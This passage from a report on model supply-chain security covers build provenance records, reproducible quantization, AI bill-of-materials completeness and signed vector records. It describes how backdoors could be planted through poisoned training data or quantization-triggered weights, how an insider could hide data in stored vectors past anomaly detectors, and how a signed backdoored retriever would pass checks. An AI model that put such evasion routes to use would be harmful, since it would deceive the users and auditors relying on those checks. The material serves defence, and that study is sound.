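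SLSA is a framework for securing software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its provenance record lists the system that did the build, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of everything the build used. For a model, the "build" would be a training run or a conversion.

The third kind is the base-model field on hubs such as Hugging Face, which is the easiest to find and the weakest as evidence.

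Suppose Northstar fine-tunes bge-m3 on Spanish contracts and publishes a smaller, quantized version. These are the entries a user would want.

| Field | Useful entry | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | BAAI/bge-m3 and the full commit hash | Compare the two models on the same questions |
| Training data | Name, version and SHA-256 of every file | Check whether a "public" dataset really is the public copy |
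| Training code | Repository, commit and settings | Repeat the training |
| Conversion | Program, version, build settings and any calibration file | Repeat the conversion and compare the files |

The second row matters most for backdoors that attackers plant through training data. However, a dishonest publisher who used an altered copy of the public dataset can still enter the original's hashes.

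in-toto, a framework for signed records of each production step, makes this kind of lie harder. As Nesbitt describes it, the project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each. Every step then signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A verifier can check that the file that came out of training is the same one that went into the conversion. The plan can also require two independent parties to perform a step and get the same output, so that one dishonest party isn't enough.

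Training is poorly suited to that last requirement, because two runs on graphics cards with the same data usually produce slightly different weights. The alternative is for someone other than the publisher to monitor the training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research systems that do this. One, AIBoMGen, produces a signed record of the datasets and the environment during training. Others use special hardware to attest to the process. The user must still trust the platform or the hardware, but the publisher can no longer invent the hashes.

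### Why users can rarely check a converted model

Many users run quantized copies of a model instead of the original weights, and someone other than the original publisher usually makes these copies. The original's signature does not cover them because quantization changes the weights. Checking this conversion should be easier than checking training because conversion is a short calculation with a fixed procedure. Liu and Tsai (2026) tested this expectation in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

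Whoever converts a model could sign the converted copy, but they could also add a backdoor before signing it. To verify that the copy came from the original, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that qualified, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Nineteen named the version of the conversion program on their description pages, but none of the 198 gave the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

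That arithmetic setting can affect the result because computers round. Rounded to three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A processor that does both operations in a single step rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. Such differences can lead the program to choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the file's hash. The effect on quality is negligible. In one test, the two versions of a model had perplexities of 10.750 and 10.744.

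The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. When they added two missing details, the arithmetic setting and the level of precision for each part of the network, they reproduced seven exactly on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor. The zero out of 198 therefore reflects incomplete records, and adding a few lines to each description would fix much of the problem.

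One input, the calibration file used in some conversions, could not be reproduced. This file records how strongly each weight matters for sample texts. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same texts with the same program version, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. When they used the recomputed file in the conversion, 141 of the model's 335 arrays changed. The publisher therefore has to supply the original file and its hash.

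An approximate comparison would be a weak substitute for an exact match. When the verifier didn't know the build settings, randomly placed changes to as much as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among the harmless differences, and the statistical test missed a targeted edit entirely. But even if the hashes match exactly and nobody tampered with the conversion, an attacker can have chosen original weights that look normal and misbehave only after quantization.

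### Records with little in them

Erfan and colleagues measured how much information public models provide for a bill of materials. They ran a generator from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores a record by

score = P · Σᵢ (fields present in category i / fields in category i) · wᵢ

where the weights wᵢ of the five categories add up to 100 and P is a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3.

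Even that number overstates how well the repositories are documented. Twenty points are for required fields such as the format version, which the generator writes into every record. The lowest score was 46.6, so a repository with hardly any documentation still got almost half the points. The individual fields are more informative.

| Information | Models that provide it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
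| Training dataset | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The study measured whether an entry exists, not whether it is true. An entry that names a dataset also doesn't identify the dataset's exact contents unless it includes a hash. Liu and Tsai noticed that when a repository holds a converted copy of a fine-tuned model, the base-model field may name the fine-tuned model's parent instead of the weights that the publisher converted. The weights and calibration data were available for 75% of their 198 repositories if they counted a declared base model as a source, but for only 56% if they required full-precision weights in the repository itself.

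Governments have begun to specify what these records should contain. On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first minimum elements for AI bills of materials, which add to the ordinary software inventory. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) lists hashes, identifiers and dependencies among the familiar elements, and model lineage, training properties and dataset origins among the new ones. These elements cover most of what a user of a tuned embedding model needs. They are recommendations, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The US agency CISA and its partners updated the equivalent list for software in general on 29 July.

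### A signature for every stored vector

None of these records protects the vectors in an index after a team has built it. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) shows how an insider could exploit this. An employee who is allowed to add documents and read database backups could hide confidential data in the vectors by changing their numbers slightly, which leaves search working as before, and then take a backup home. In Wanger's tests, two standard anomaly detectors did no better than guessing when the change was a small rotation. None of the seven vector stores Wanger surveyed checks by default whether a stored vector matches the one the model produced.

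Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, attaches a signed record to each vector. It contains the name of the model, the date, the number of dimensions and two hashes:

source hash = SHA-256(text of the passage)

vector hash = SHA-256(bytes of the vector)

The embedding service signs this record as soon as the model produces the vector. The search program can check the record before passing the passage to the language model. If the check fails, Wanger recommends removing the vector from the search and embedding the passage again.

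In the kettle example, the passage about descaling has the vector (0.8, −0.6). Someone with access to the database could change it to (0.8, 0.6), which would put it first for questions about returns. The vector's hash would no longer match the record. But if a tampered embedding model had produced (0.8, 0.6), the service would have signed that vector and the check would succeed.

| Event | Result of the check |
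|---|---|
| Someone changes a stored vector | Vector tampered |
| Someone changes the text of a passage | Source mismatch |
| A re-embedding job stops halfway | Model mismatch for the old vectors |
| An outsider adds a vector with a homemade record | Unknown key or invalid signature |
| A backdoored model produces the vector | Success |
| The parser misreads the document | Success |

The third row is a reason VectorPin could be useful even to a team that doesn't fear insiders. VectorPin puts a model identifier on every vector, which an index manifest alone does not do. But the check compares only the model's name, and a replaced model can keep its name, so a team should also fill in and compare the optional field for the model's hash.

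The basic record also doesn't include where a vector belongs. An attacker with access to the database could copy a passage, with its vector and record, from one customer's collection into another's, and the copy would pass the check. Wanger reserves optional fields for the collection, the record and the customer to prevent this.

Signed records add moderate overhead. Each record takes roughly 450 bytes, compared with 4,096 for a vector of 1,024 numbers, so storage grows by about a tenth. Signing a million vectors should take a few minutes at most, much less than embedding them. Protecting the key is more work, because anyone who obtains it can sign any vector. The database also has to return each vector exactly as it received it. Some databases compress vectors so heavily that they can't, and the check would then fail for every passage.

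### When the publisher signs a backdoored model

The main objection to these measures is that a signature proves only who approved the files and that they haven't changed since. Dai and colleagues' attacker, who publishes an edited retriever on a hub, could sign it with an ordinary email account, and every check would succeed. An honest publisher could also unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. Google (2025) accepts this limit and says that users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised".

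Supporters can reply that a signature reduces the number of people a user has to trust. Without one, the shop relies on everyone who can change the files before they reach its server, including the hub's staff, any intruder there and the administrators of the shop's own storage. On Hugging Face in 2023, any organisation member with write permission could alter any of the organisation's models. With a signature, the shop relies only on those who can sign as Northstar. But if Northstar lets all its employees sign, the shop gains little protection from a careless or dishonest one.

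Signatures also help after a compromise. Suppose Northstar learns that an intruder used its signing account for a week in March. The public log lists every signature from that week, including any for models that Northstar never published, and users can compare those entries with the models they run. Attestations similarly helped investigators after the Ultralytics attack.

Provenance records extend such a recall to derived models. BAAI's bge-m3 has hundreds of fine-tuned variants, whose users might not hear about a fault in the original. If each variant's record included the exact commit of its base model, a program could find the affected ones. Mihai Maruseac of Google, quoted by OpenSSF, argues that with tamper-proof and verifiable claims about models, "we can inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents". Such inspection is still a long way off, because datasets are named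 for only 39% of models, usually without hashes.

A signature gives the least reason to trust a model when its publisher is unknown. A company that signs a backdoored model under its own domain leaves lasting evidence against itself, but an attacker loses nothing by signing with a throwaway account. A firm that wants a retriever tuned on Spanish law, for example, may find only variants from unknown publishers. A valid signature would let the firm confirm that later downloads come from the same publisher as the first. That is useful if the firm has already tested the model, but it is no reason to trust the model before then.
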